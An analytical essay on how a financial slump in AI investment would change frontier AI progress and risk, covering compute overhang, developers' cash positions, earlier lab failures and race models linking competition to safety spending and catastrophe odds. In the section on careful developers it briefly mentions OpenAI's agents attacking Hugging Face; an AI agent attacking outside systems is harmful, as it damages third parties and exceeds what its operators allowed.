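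These winters are poor evidence of what a shortage of money does on its own. Funders left largely because the methods had disappointed them, so progress would probably have slowed anyway. AI developers are also now among the main customers for advanced chips, so a slump in AI would slow the improvement of chips, which the earlier winters did not do.

The dot-com crash comes closer to a purely financial slump, because the internet worked and people wanted it. The Nasdaq fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. Many internet companies closed, and telecoms companies that had borrowed to lay fibre-optic cable went bankrupt or stopped building. The cable stayed in the ground, new owners often bought it cheaply, and the number of people online kept rising. EconoFact, an economics website, notes that earlier waves of technology had busts too, even where the innovations eventually became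 foundational.

After the dot-com crash, the number of internet users could keep growing because companies had already laid more cable than anyone needed. Similarly, people and businesses could keep adopting AI after a crash, using existing data centres. But each new generation of frontier models has so far needed more compute than the last, so the dot-com crash is a better guide to the spread of AI than to how fast developers improve it.

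### When AI does the research

The delay would be different if AI systems took over much of the work of improving AI. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, asks whether progress could then accelerate without new chips or additional human researchers. In his model, this requires improvements in both capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of research it does per unit of compute. If only capability improved, developers would spread the same chips over more and more tasks, and if only efficiency improved, the tasks that still needed people would delay the rest.

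For each kind, Tadepalli estimates a rate of return, which is the number of times that kind of improvement doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1. He estimates a return of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52), which is just above the threshold. Progress took off in 49% of his simulations overall, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

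The simulations that take off do so with a fixed stock of chips. A slump that only stopped the stock from growing would therefore not prevent the acceleration, though it could delay the point at which AI systems became good enough to start it. If the simulations are right, money affects timing most before AI does most of the research, so a later slump would cause less delay.

But Tadepalli's model counts only the chips that run the automated researchers, and leaves out the possibility that those researchers would have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Whitfill and colleagues treat experimental compute as the constraint, so their model rules out a take-off without new chips by assumption. Neither paper can establish which assumption is right.

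*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data to estimate how easily research labour can replace compute, and gets two conflicting results. Its measure is the elasticity of substitution, where values above 1 mean that replacement is easy and 0 means that it is impossible. Counting all research compute gives 2.58, which suggests that additional labour could make up for missing chips. Counting only experiments near the scale of frontier models gives −0.10, which is indistinguishable from 0. If researchers need these large experiments, an investment slump would hold back automated researchers about as much as human ones.

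Even forecasts of rapid automated research usually assume some new hardware. In the conservative scenario of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), training runs stop growing once AI matches human researchers, but total AI research effort still grows fivefold each year for a decade. Part of that growth comes from inference compute, which doubles every year. A long investment slump would also slow that growth in compute.

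### Compute overhang

A delay might not last if it left a compute overhang, meaning more usable computing power than current systems exploit, which would allow a sudden jump in capability. Suppose developers can't afford to train larger models for two years, while the world's stock of chips still grows 1.5 times a year and algorithms improve 3 times a year. When money returned, developers could train a model with 2.25 × 9, or about 20 times, the effective compute of their last one. They could make nineteen months of normal progress in a single step, leaving them only five months behind the old trend.

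Jeffrey Heninger explains in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* why a rapid catch-up might be worse than steady growth. Safety researchers would have less time to work with the most advanced models, and society would have less time to adjust to each level of capability before the next arrived. He was writing about a legal ban on AI progress, under which chips would pile up because nobody was allowed to use them for training. In an investment slump, owners would rather rent their chips out cheaply, perhaps to a rival developer, than leave them idle. That would use up some of the overhang before investment recovered.

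The main objection to the idea that progress would catch up later is that developers would have fewer chips to catch up with. A model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), can be used to estimate how much this matters. Gan considers a developer whose compute doubles every six months and who would reach a final milestone in eighteen months at full speed. He assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. If the developer stops improving its models for the first twelve months but keeps adding chips, it resumes with four times the compute it started with and, by his formula, reaches the milestone only about five months late. If no chips arrived during those twelve months, it would finish twelve months late. All of the catch-up comes from chips added during the pause, and a slump would reduce the number added.

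Chips also age faster than the buildings that house them. Nathaniel Norman, an investor quoted in Khaleej Times' *Post US elections* (2026), says a data-centre building may last decades while the equipment inside has "a different timetable". If chips stay useful for three years or a little longer, most of those bought just before a two-year slump would still be worth using when it ended. After a four-year slump, mainly the buildings and power connections would still be useful.

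Some knowledge would be lost as well. Heninger expects investors to return to a field fairly quickly after a pause, but talented people more slowly, since by then they have other careers and students have chosen other subjects. Chip factories produce more usable chips as their staff gain experience, and nobody gains that experience at a factory that was never built. The lead times that slow growth in a boom would also slow the recovery. Developers could immediately use the chips left over from the slump, but would wait a year or two for new data centres and longer for new factories.

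Heninger also looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies. He went through several hundred graphs, from a database of 135 cost and production records and from 21 case studies of technological progress. He looked for steady growth, then a pause with an outside cause, then rapid catch-up as better inputs became available.

He found one partial example, the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the war and did not properly resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, and once drivers could put them into cars, the record rose very fast for two years. It did not quite get back to the old trend, and then it stalled again. Optical cables also show a pause and a rapid recovery, but the cause was technical, as one generation of cable needed three new inventions to work together. Commenters on the survey discussed the growth of navies between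 the world wars as a possible counterexample. The US navy may have followed something like the pattern, but none of the other great powers' navies did.

The survey makes a full catch-up look unlikely, but its several hundred graphs are weaker evidence than they might seem. Few of the technologies went through a long pause with an outside cause while their main input kept improving, so few could have shown an overhang. One of Heninger's explanations, that governments rarely lift a temporary ban completely, also doesn't carry over to a slump, because investors have often returned in force after a crash. His other two explanations apply at least as well to a slump as to a ban, because a slump also ends the hype that attracted money and talent and reduces the demand that pays for better chips.

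An overhang would be largest if developers lost their funding while chip makers kept theirs. That could happen for a year or two, because manufacturers have orders to fill. It is much less likely to last, because those orders come from the developers and their cloud suppliers.

A fast catch-up might also be less dangerous than it sounds. In Gan's scenario, a twelve-month pause at the start lowers the probability of losing control of AI by 4.7 percentage points, even if nobody learns anything about safety during it. This is because the developer waits while its models are still fairly weak, then spends less time with each of the stronger ones. A pause that begins after about month 13 of the 18 raises that probability, because the developer is waiting with a dangerous model already in use. These numbers are based on judgements, not measurements, and assume that a given advance is equally risky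 at any speed. People who worry about overhang doubt that assumption, and Gan notes that if hurried advances are more dangerous, a fast catch-up could add risk instead.

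## Which developers fail when money runs short?

OpenAI is the large developer most likely to run short of money in a long slump. It spends more than twice what it earns, and no richer company owns it. Google, Meta and xAI can draw on other businesses, and Anthropic has enough cash to last for years. The best-known AI developers that ran short in the past stayed open but stopped training large models and looked for cheaper work, while richer companies hired their leading researchers. In assessing risk, that counts as failure even if the company survives, because it no longer develops frontier AI.

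### What keeps a developer going

A developer can keep working until its cash runs out. How long that takes depends on its reserves and on how far its spending exceeds its revenue. Debt can shorten that time, because the developer may be unable to replace a loan that falls due during a slump. Long contracts for computing can have a similar effect, since the developer may owe the money even if its customers leave.

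Some developers can also expect help from a parent company with profits from an older business, a government that wants a national AI company, or a wealthy owner willing to lose money for years. But a parent company can close a laboratory even when it could easily afford to keep it.

Revenue is less dependable than it looks, because customers switch between models quickly. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026) describes a Wall Street Journal chart of what businesses spend on OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's share rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% after it launched GPT-6 in September, then fell to the mid-30s. The data come from OpenRouter, a service that makes switching unusually easy, so the chart probably exaggerates how quickly most customers switch.

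### OpenAI and Anthropic

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, compared with $567 million for Anthropic. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, reports that the Financial Times made this comparison and added that OpenAI had lost more in one quarter than Anthropic had in its whole existence.

Exame points out that an operating loss differs from cash spent, partly because it includes shares given to staff. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's loss for the same quarter at $10.9 billion. The lower figure probably leaves out those shares. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) gives Anthropic an adjusted margin of 15% on revenue of $16.96 billion, so the equivalent figure for Anthropic is a profit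 of about $2.5 billion. The gap between the two companies is about $13 billion on either measure. According to the same article, their revenues are hard to compare because Anthropic counts all its sales through cloud companies as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them.

Net losses are a misleading guide to which developers are short of money. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) attributes $72.4 billion of it to notes that investors could exchange for shares. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. Thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts the company's cash flow for those six months at positive $3.9 billion. OpenAI's net loss for 2025 was about $39 billion, or $8 billion without such items, according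 to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Financials Leaked Ahead Of IPO* (2026).

Cash burn, the amount by which a company's cash shrinks before it raises more, is a better guide to survival. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI also expects to burn $40 billion in 2027. OpenAI had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI Faces Financial Difficulties* (2026). (The $130 billion on its balance sheet presumably includes other investments.)

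Suppose OpenAI starts 2027 with $85 billion and raises nothing more. Its forecast for the year assumes that revenue will triple to $105 billion. If revenue falls short and OpenAI spends as planned anyway, the cash runs down much faster:

| OpenAI's revenue in 2027 | Cash burned in 2027 | Cash left at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| $105bn (its forecast) | $40bn | $45bn |
| $75bn | $70bn | $15bn |
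| $50bn (the rate in November 2026) | $95bn | None after about November |

The lower rows are too pessimistic, because serving fewer customers costs less and OpenAI would surely cut its spending before the money ran out. But even the forecast leads to a shortage. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) describes a July presentation that projected a total cash burn of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. If that total still holds, about $193 billion of it falls in the last three years, or $64 billion a year. OpenAI would then need new money before the end of 2028.

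Anthropic is much less likely to run short of money, mainly because it has spent so little of what investors gave it. It had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. In November it received another $117.6 billion from its listing and the private share sale, which would bring the total to about $249 billion, before fees and anything it has earned or spent since June.

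Anthropic will need some of its reserves if customers leave. Mint reports that it has agreed to pay more than $475 billion for computing over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. Spread evenly, that is between $48 billion and $68 billion a year. If Anthropic's revenue halved from its third-quarter rate, it would take in about $34 billion a year, which would not even cover the contracts. The reserves could fill a gap of that size for several years. A smaller developer with the same contracts and no reserves would struggle to make its payments within months.

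### Developers with other income or a backer

Google can pay for AI out of advertising and cloud computing, but its parent company, Alphabet, has also turned to investors. Alphabet increased its share offerings in 2026 to $84.75 billion, according to Business Standard's *Meta eyes record $95 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026). It doesn't publish a separate profit or loss for its Gemini models, so outsiders cannot tell how large a subsidy they need.

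Meta's position is similar but a little tighter. At the end of September it had $82.45 billion in cash and securities and $80.92 billion of long-term debt. Its free cash flow that quarter was negative $2.12 billion, the first negative figure in more than ten years. It plans to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares. Mark Zuckerberg controls the company through his voting rights, and many of the new shares will carry no vote, so investors who dislike his spending can refuse to buy shares but can't outvote him.

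xAI, which makes the Grok models, has belonged to Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company SpaceX since early 2026. Sriram (2026), in *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, reports that the AI business took in $7.6 billion in the third quarter, while SpaceX spent $16.4 billion on equipment for it. SpaceX as a whole made a profit of $4.4 billion, and it had raised $86 billion from its own listing in June.

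Most of xAI's revenue from AI comes from renting data centres to other developers, including Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's contract is worth $120.5 billion through 2029, but Mint reports that either company can cancel it with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic cancelled to save money, xAI would lose income at the same time. xAI's owner, SpaceX, might also decide that renting out chips is more profitable than training Grok on them, in which case xAI would leave the frontier without being short of money.

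The French company Mistral is far smaller. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, most of it from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. The French state's investment bank is also a shareholder, and the government wants an alternative to American models, so it might well rescue Mistral. But keeping the company in business would cost much less than keeping it at the frontier. Every quarter, SpaceX spends several times as much on AI equipment as Mistral raised in 2025.

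Chinese developers get their money from different sources. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can pay for AI with revenue from shopping, games and advertising. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for its early models with trading profits. Zhipu took money from state-owned funds in several cities in 2025. It and its rival MiniMax then listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Both depend on shareholders, much as Anthropic does, but have far smaller reserves.

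The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* quotes Lizzi Lee, a specialist on the Chinese economy, who thought in 2025 that China was less exposed to a crash because its government and investors focused more on using AI in factories and public services than on frontier models. That focus would protect Chinese AI companies in general better than the few that train the largest models.

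### Where earlier casualties went

Three American start-ups gave up the race in 2024, and a much larger company took on the leading staff of each.

Inflection, the maker of the chatbot Pi, raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and planned a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia chips. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of the staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, largely for a licence to use Inflection's models. Inflection continued under a new chief executive and sold software to businesses. Suleyman's team at Microsoft later trained its own large model, which it released for testing in August 2025.

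Adept, which was building AI agents for office work, followed in June. Its founders and part of its team joined Amazon, which also licensed its technology. Adept said that continuing to train its own models would have meant devoting much of its attention to raising money. In August Google hired the founders of Character.AI and about 30 of its roughly 130 employees, and reportedly paid $2.7 billion for a licence. One founder, Noam Shazeer, became a technical leader of Gemini. Character.AI kept its users and relied increasingly on models that others had trained.

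The chips are harder to trace than the people. These start-ups rented much of their computing, so when they stopped training, the chips stayed with the cloud companies, which could rent them to others. Character.AI had been a Google cloud customer, so both its researchers and some of the chips it had used became available to Google.

In China, 01.AI and Baichuan similarly kept developing products but left the expensive training to other companies. 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, announced in January 2025 that it would stop training the largest models and set up a joint laboratory with Alibaba. According to Chinese press reports, many of its training staff moved to Alibaba. 01.AI then sold business services built on DeepSeek's models, which anyone could download. Baichuan turned to medicine and built its 2025 medical model on Alibaba's Qwen.

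All of these developers gave up during a boom, when their rivals had plenty of money to hire people and buy licences. In a slump, rivals would have less. OpenAI would also be much harder to absorb than Inflection was, because it has far more staff and much larger contracts. Microsoft, already a large shareholder, could afford to hire many of OpenAI's researchers, but it would probably not want to take over $750 billion of computing plans.

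### Do careful developers fail first?

Safety work costs money, so a slump might remove the developers that do most of it. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that safety research competes with model development for computing, money and skilled people, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. In one sample week in July, the company used 6% of its research computing for safety. A rival that did no safety research would have about 6% more computing for other research. If a developer's computing grows 2.2-fold a year, that advantage equals only about a month of growth.

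Delaying a release probably costs a developer more than safety research does. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed training a powerful model over security concerns. Anthropic's prospectus also describes constant new releases as necessary to keep customers. If OpenAI's share of business spending could triple in nine months and then lose more than half of that gain in about two, a careful company that released a model a few months late might lose far more than it spends on safety research. In a slump, only a developer with large reserves could wait for customers to return.

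The argument also assumes that idealistic start-ups are poor, which is no longer true of Anthropic, the best-known one. It had more cash at the end of June than Meta had three months later. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024, fits the assumption better. It had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without offering a product, so it depended entirely on investors' patience.

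A slump might instead remove reckless developers, because those that borrow and spend fastest run out of money first. OpenAI spends fast. It raised its planned spending on computing from $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July, and its 2026 cash burn is running about 80% above forecast. But Dina (2026), in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*, reports that it had no debt in June. Companies like CoreWeave and Oracle borrowed to build data centres for it, and a wave of defaults would hit them before it hit OpenAI.

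Financial recklessness may also be a poor guide to how careful a developer is about safety. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, graded eight developers on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba got a D or lower. All five low-graded developers had a rich parent company, a controlling owner or state money behind them. The two with the highest grades had raised most of their money from outside investors, who are more likely to hold back in a slump.

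Eight developers are too few to establish a pattern, and there are exceptions. Google has a very rich parent and a middling grade, and Anthropic's founders will control it through a special share with 50.1% of the votes. The grades also depend heavily on what companies publish, and they were given before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Careful and careless developers may differ less in practice than their grades do. thezvi concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and that it plays down how much it would give up for safety.

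Size explains the events of 2024 better than caution does. Inflection had signed the same voluntary safety commitments at the White House as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Character.AI had a much worse reputation, and parents later sued it, alleging that its chatbots had harmed their children. Both companies lacked the revenue to keep up with rivals hundreds of times richer.

Cheap chips after a crash would not necessarily let small companies compete again. Mihir Kshirsagar, a technology-policy specialist at Princeton cited by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that newcomers with three-year-old chips could not challenge companies that can afford the latest ones. Large companies can also benefit from a start-up's troubles. If Anthropic failed, Amazon and Google would be well placed to take over its work, because they own shares in it, sell it computing, resell its models and compete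 with it.

Income from another business therefore seems to be the best predictor of survival. If money ran short now, the survivors would be slightly less careful on average, because OpenAI is the large developer most at risk and its grade was among the best. That conclusion depends almost entirely on OpenAI, whose record has worsened since the institute graded it.

### An example with ten developers

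Even a slump that mostly removes careful developers can lower the total risk. Suppose there are ten developers of equal size, five with a hazard of 1 and five with a hazard of 3, for an average of 2 and a total of 20. If four careful developers and one careless one fail, one careful and four careless developers remain. Provided nobody takes over the abandoned work, the total falls to 13, even though the average rises to 2.6.

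If the survivors divide all the abandoned work equally, each of them doubles in size and the total rises to 26. The outcome is very different when most of the failures are careless:

| Who fails | Average hazard of survivors | Total if no work is displaced | Total if all of it is displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Four careful, one careless | 2.6 | 13 | 26 |
| One careful, four careless | 1.4 | 7 | 14 |

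If most of the developers that fail are careful, the total rises above its original level of 20 once the survivors take over more than about 54% of the work, but if most are careless, it stays below 20 even if the survivors take over all of it.

The same pattern holds on a smaller scale if only one of the ten developers fails. If that developer is a careful one, the total falls from 20 to 19, but it rises above 20 if the other nine take over more than about 47% of its work. OpenAI's failure would resemble this case if its C+ fairly reflects how careful it is, although the changes would be larger because OpenAI makes up much more than a tenth of the frontier.

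## Would the surviving developers take more care or less?

A slump could make the surviving developers either more careful or less careful. With fewer rivals and perhaps a smaller reward for winning, they would have less reason to hurry. But some would be short of money, and companies in other industries have neglected safety in that position. Models of AI races suggest that reduced competition could make developers much more careful, but only if they believe AI is very dangerous. For a developer that is running out of cash, the lack of money probably matters more.

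### How rivals affect safety

The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which depends on luck, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

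A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. The number *e* measures enmity, from 0, where the teams don't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The second team can overtake only by setting its own safety below *s* − Δ, so it would score less than *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it scores (1 − *e*) × *s*. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as

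*s* ≤ Δ ÷ *e*

With full enmity, a leader that is 0.2 ahead in capability can choose a safety level of at most 0.2 without losing the race, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Extra teams tend to narrow the lead. If every capability between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the average gap between the best two teams is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. With full enmity, the chance of disaster therefore rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five.

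A slump that removed some teams would have the opposite effect, but it matters which ones fail. If the second team drops out, the leader has more room for safety, but if the third drops out, nothing changes, because the leader was only guarding against the second. Armstrong and his colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that can see a rival just ahead knows that a small cut in safety would win the race.

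### Racing for a prize

That model includes neither the teams' budgets nor the value of winning. Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) adds a commercial prize and a timeline. Several labs start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and work towards AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses *x*, the share of its compute that goes into making models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

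A higher *x* brings a lab to the finish sooner. It also changes the cumulative hazard *H*, the danger summed over every month. The probability of a catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*). Slower work gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability arrives, but it also keeps dangerous models in use for longer at each level. With Gan's numbers, the extra learning outweighs the longer exposure, so delay reduces risk. If safety researchers learned nothing in the extra time, delay would increase risk.

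Each lab has a business worth *B*, and the lab that becomes the commercial leader wins an extra prize, Π. Every month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a given rival by exp(κ), so κ measures how much speed counts. A catastrophe at any lab destroys everything that all of them own. Each lab therefore tries to maximise

(chance of no catastrophe) × exp(−*r* × arrival date) × (*B* + *p* × Π)

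where *p* is its chance of winning the prize and *r* is the monthly rate at which it discounts later income.

Let *V* be the amount by which one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard. With *N* identical labs, no lab wants to change its pace when

*V* = *N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π

where π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, or Π ÷ (Π + *N* × *B*). The first term contains *N* because a lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates, while it enjoys the full benefit of finishing early. The second term comes from the contest, since a lab that gains a month improves its odds at the expense of *N* − 1 rivals.

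A rule that set the same *x* for every lab would remove the contest, because nobody could get ahead. It would also make the labs take all of the danger into account. They would do best to keep slowing down until *V* fell to *r*.

Gan takes the level of danger from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which three companies take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. He sets *r* at 0.25% a month and π at one half. He then assumes that racing labs put half their compute into research, and chooses κ so that the equation gives that share. The resulting κ is 0.075, which means that a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds by 2.5.

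With these numbers, the right-hand side of the equation is about 8.3%. If all three labs waited a month, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%, but no lab would choose to wait on its own. Under a common rule, the labs would accept a month's delay for about a thirtieth of that reduction in hazard.

| Case in Gan's model | Share of compute for research | Months to finish | Probability of catastrophe |
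|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three labs racing, π cut from 0.5 to 0.25 | 8% | 29 | 49% |
| Three labs, speed has no effect on who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan assumed the speed of the race, so the model isn't evidence that real labs race that fast. The model is more useful for working out what would make them race less.

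### What a slump would change in the race

A smaller prize slows the race sharply. Halving π, the prize's share of the value of a developer's business, from a half to a quarter cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, almost as much as a common rule with a twelve-month limit does. But for π to fall that far, the prize must lose two thirds of its value while the rest of the business loses none.

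A fall in AI shares would probably reduce the value of both the business and the prize. If both fall by the same proportion, π stays at one half and the labs race as before. If the business loses half its value and the prize loses nothing, π rises to two thirds, which is enough to push the labs to the highest research share the model allows, 95%. Something like this could happen in a real slump, because a developer with disappointing current sales may pin even more of its hopes on being first to a much more powerful system.

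Higher interest rates would also give labs a reason to hurry. If they discounted later income at 12% a year instead of 3%, the right-hand side of the equation would rise from 8.3% to 10.5%, and they would put more than three quarters of their compute into research. In Gan's model, however, labs can't run short of money, and their compute doubles every six months regardless. In a real slump, more expensive borrowing would slow the growth of compute while making each developer more impatient.

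The failure of one lab has a clearer effect. Going from three labs to two lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53%. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, reaches a compatible result from different assumptions. As Gan describes it, firms in the paper's model share a fixed pool of resources, and each decides once how to divide its part between speed and safety. When more firms share the pool, more of it goes to speed.

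In Gan's model, each lab has its own compute, which disappears if the lab fails. In reality, rivals would probably take over at least some of a failed lab's chips, so it may be more realistic to assume a fixed pool of compute. Even under that assumption, Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues' result suggests that a few large survivors would put more of the pool into safety than many small firms would.

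### How much depends on the danger

Gan also ran the numbers for a full-speed risk of 25%, and the prize then matters less:

| | Risk of 75% at full speed | Risk of 25% at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in hazard that would make a racing lab accept a month's delay | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Risk under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Share of the gap between racing and a common rule that closes if speed no longer affects the prize | 91% | 69% |
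| The same share, averaged over both orders of removing the two causes | 65% | 44% |

The last row is lower because the two causes of racing reinforce each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger it creates reacts three times as strongly to every reward for speed, so whichever cause Gan removes first accounts for most of the effect.

If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, labs would still race, putting more than half their compute into research, even if speed had no effect on who won the prize, because they prefer earlier income and ignore most of the harm to others. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10%, according to Gan. Those estimates also cover futures in which AI develops slowly, so the researchers might give a higher figure for a race at full speed.

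A lab's pace depends on its own estimate of the risk, which may be wrong. If developers privately think the chance of catastrophe is 5%, a smaller prize would hardly slow them down, so a slump that shrank the prize would do little to protect anyone even if the true chance were 75%.

### When one survivor slows down

If one of the three labs in Gan's model cuts its research to the 0.06% that a common rule would require, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, and this reduction is 27% of what the common rule would achieve.

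When one of three evenly matched labs slows down slightly, the others slow down too if the prize is worth more than three times *B*, but speed up if it is worth less. A slump that shrank the prize would slow the race as a whole, but it would also make rivals more likely to speed up when one lab slows down. If only two labs are left, a slight slowdown by one always leads the other to slow down too.

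Extra safety research also reduces risk less than it seems to, because labs respond by racing faster. If every lab doubles its safety share to 10%, research rises from 50% to 59% of compute and the risk falls only to 67.5%. At a safety share of 25%, research rises to 75% and the risk is still 53.6%. For this reason, Gan expects little change in speed from the White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord covers controls and audits but lets each company set its own pace.

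Full publication would work better than audits in this model. If every lab released its findings at once, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace a common rule would set. But real open releases come late, leave out private research, and help foreign rivals.

### Evidence from a race experiment

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how people behaved in a simple race of this kind. Participants played in pairs. In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each later round had a one in five chance of being the last.

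A player's unsafe choices also raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. For a player who always chose unsafe development, that risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that more risk-averse people would choose unsafe development less often. Both predictions failed. People chose unsafe development frequently in every group, and about equally often at 60% and 90%.

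The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants from 172 pairs. The strongest was that participants imitated their opponents. After an opponent made an unsafe choice, a participant's odds of making one were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high, depending on the statistical model, and this is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.002 or less).

The evidence on falling behind, which gave the study its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34% in one model (*p* = 0.048) and 27% in another (*p* = 0.113). Only the first result meets the usual standard of significance, and it barely does. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimates point the other way, with those further ahead slightly more likely to make another. The researchers found these patterns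 after their predictions had failed, so somebody would need to repeat the experiment before anyone relied on the results.

If developers imitate each other as the players did, one desperate company could lower standards across the industry, and one that slowed down for lack of money could make its rivals more relaxed. But the players risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm everyone. They also all played for the same stakes, so the experiment can't show what happens when the prize shrinks.

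### What companies do when money is short

Neither the race models nor the experiment accounts for a developer that can't afford to be careful. The best evidence about such developers comes from other industries.

In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), the economist Nancy Rose studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents and near-accidents, and the link was strongest among the smaller ones. Low profits and accidents may sometimes share a cause, such as bad management, so the link alone doesn't prove that a lack of money made flying more dangerous.

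In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw came closer to isolating the effect of money. They used several methods to find companies whose finances had changed for reasons unrelated to safety. Injury rates were higher at companies with more debt, rose when companies lost cash flow, and fell when they received extra cash. They also found that companies with more injuries were worth substantially less, which suggests that many of the cuts to safety spending were bad for owners as well as workers. Companies seem to have made these cuts because they needed the cash immediately.

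AI safety research is easy to cut in the same way, because the saving is immediate and any harm comes later or not at all. A developer might also expect most of the harm to fall on other people, whereas a company whose machines injure its own staff bears more of the harm itself.

But an airline or factory that is short of money usually keeps operating, whereas a frontier developer may have to cut back on training. Training is itself a source of danger, so if the developer does 20% less development, its total risk rises only if the hazard per unit of development goes up by more than 25%. The airline and factory studies measure something closer to the hazard per unit, so they don't show whether the total would rise.

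There is some evidence of what an AI developer cuts first under pressure. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that OpenAI moved resources from experimental work to the models behind ChatGPT, according to ten current and former employees. Several people close to the company said that researchers who didn't work on language models often got too little computing power to test their ideas, or none. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, rejected this account and said that long-term research still used most of the company's compute. Money was plentiful at the time, and the pressure came from Google and Anthropic. Long-term research isn't the same as safety research, but both are far from the product, so a shortage of money might threaten both.

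### Who gives up compute for safety

A developer that wants to do more safety research has to take compute from other uses. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan compares taking it from customers with taking it from research on more capable models. He starts from the race model's scenario, with 50% of compute in research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers, but considers a single lab under a regulator's direction.

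Suppose customers give up enough compute to raise the safety share to 14.8%. They lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. It falls to 51% if the lab does much more of the safety work early. In the best schedule Gan found, safety research starts with more than a third of all compute, and its share shrinks as capability grows. Starting early helps because the knowledge gained protects against all the later danger, and customers lose less while the models are still weak. If the full-speed risk is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

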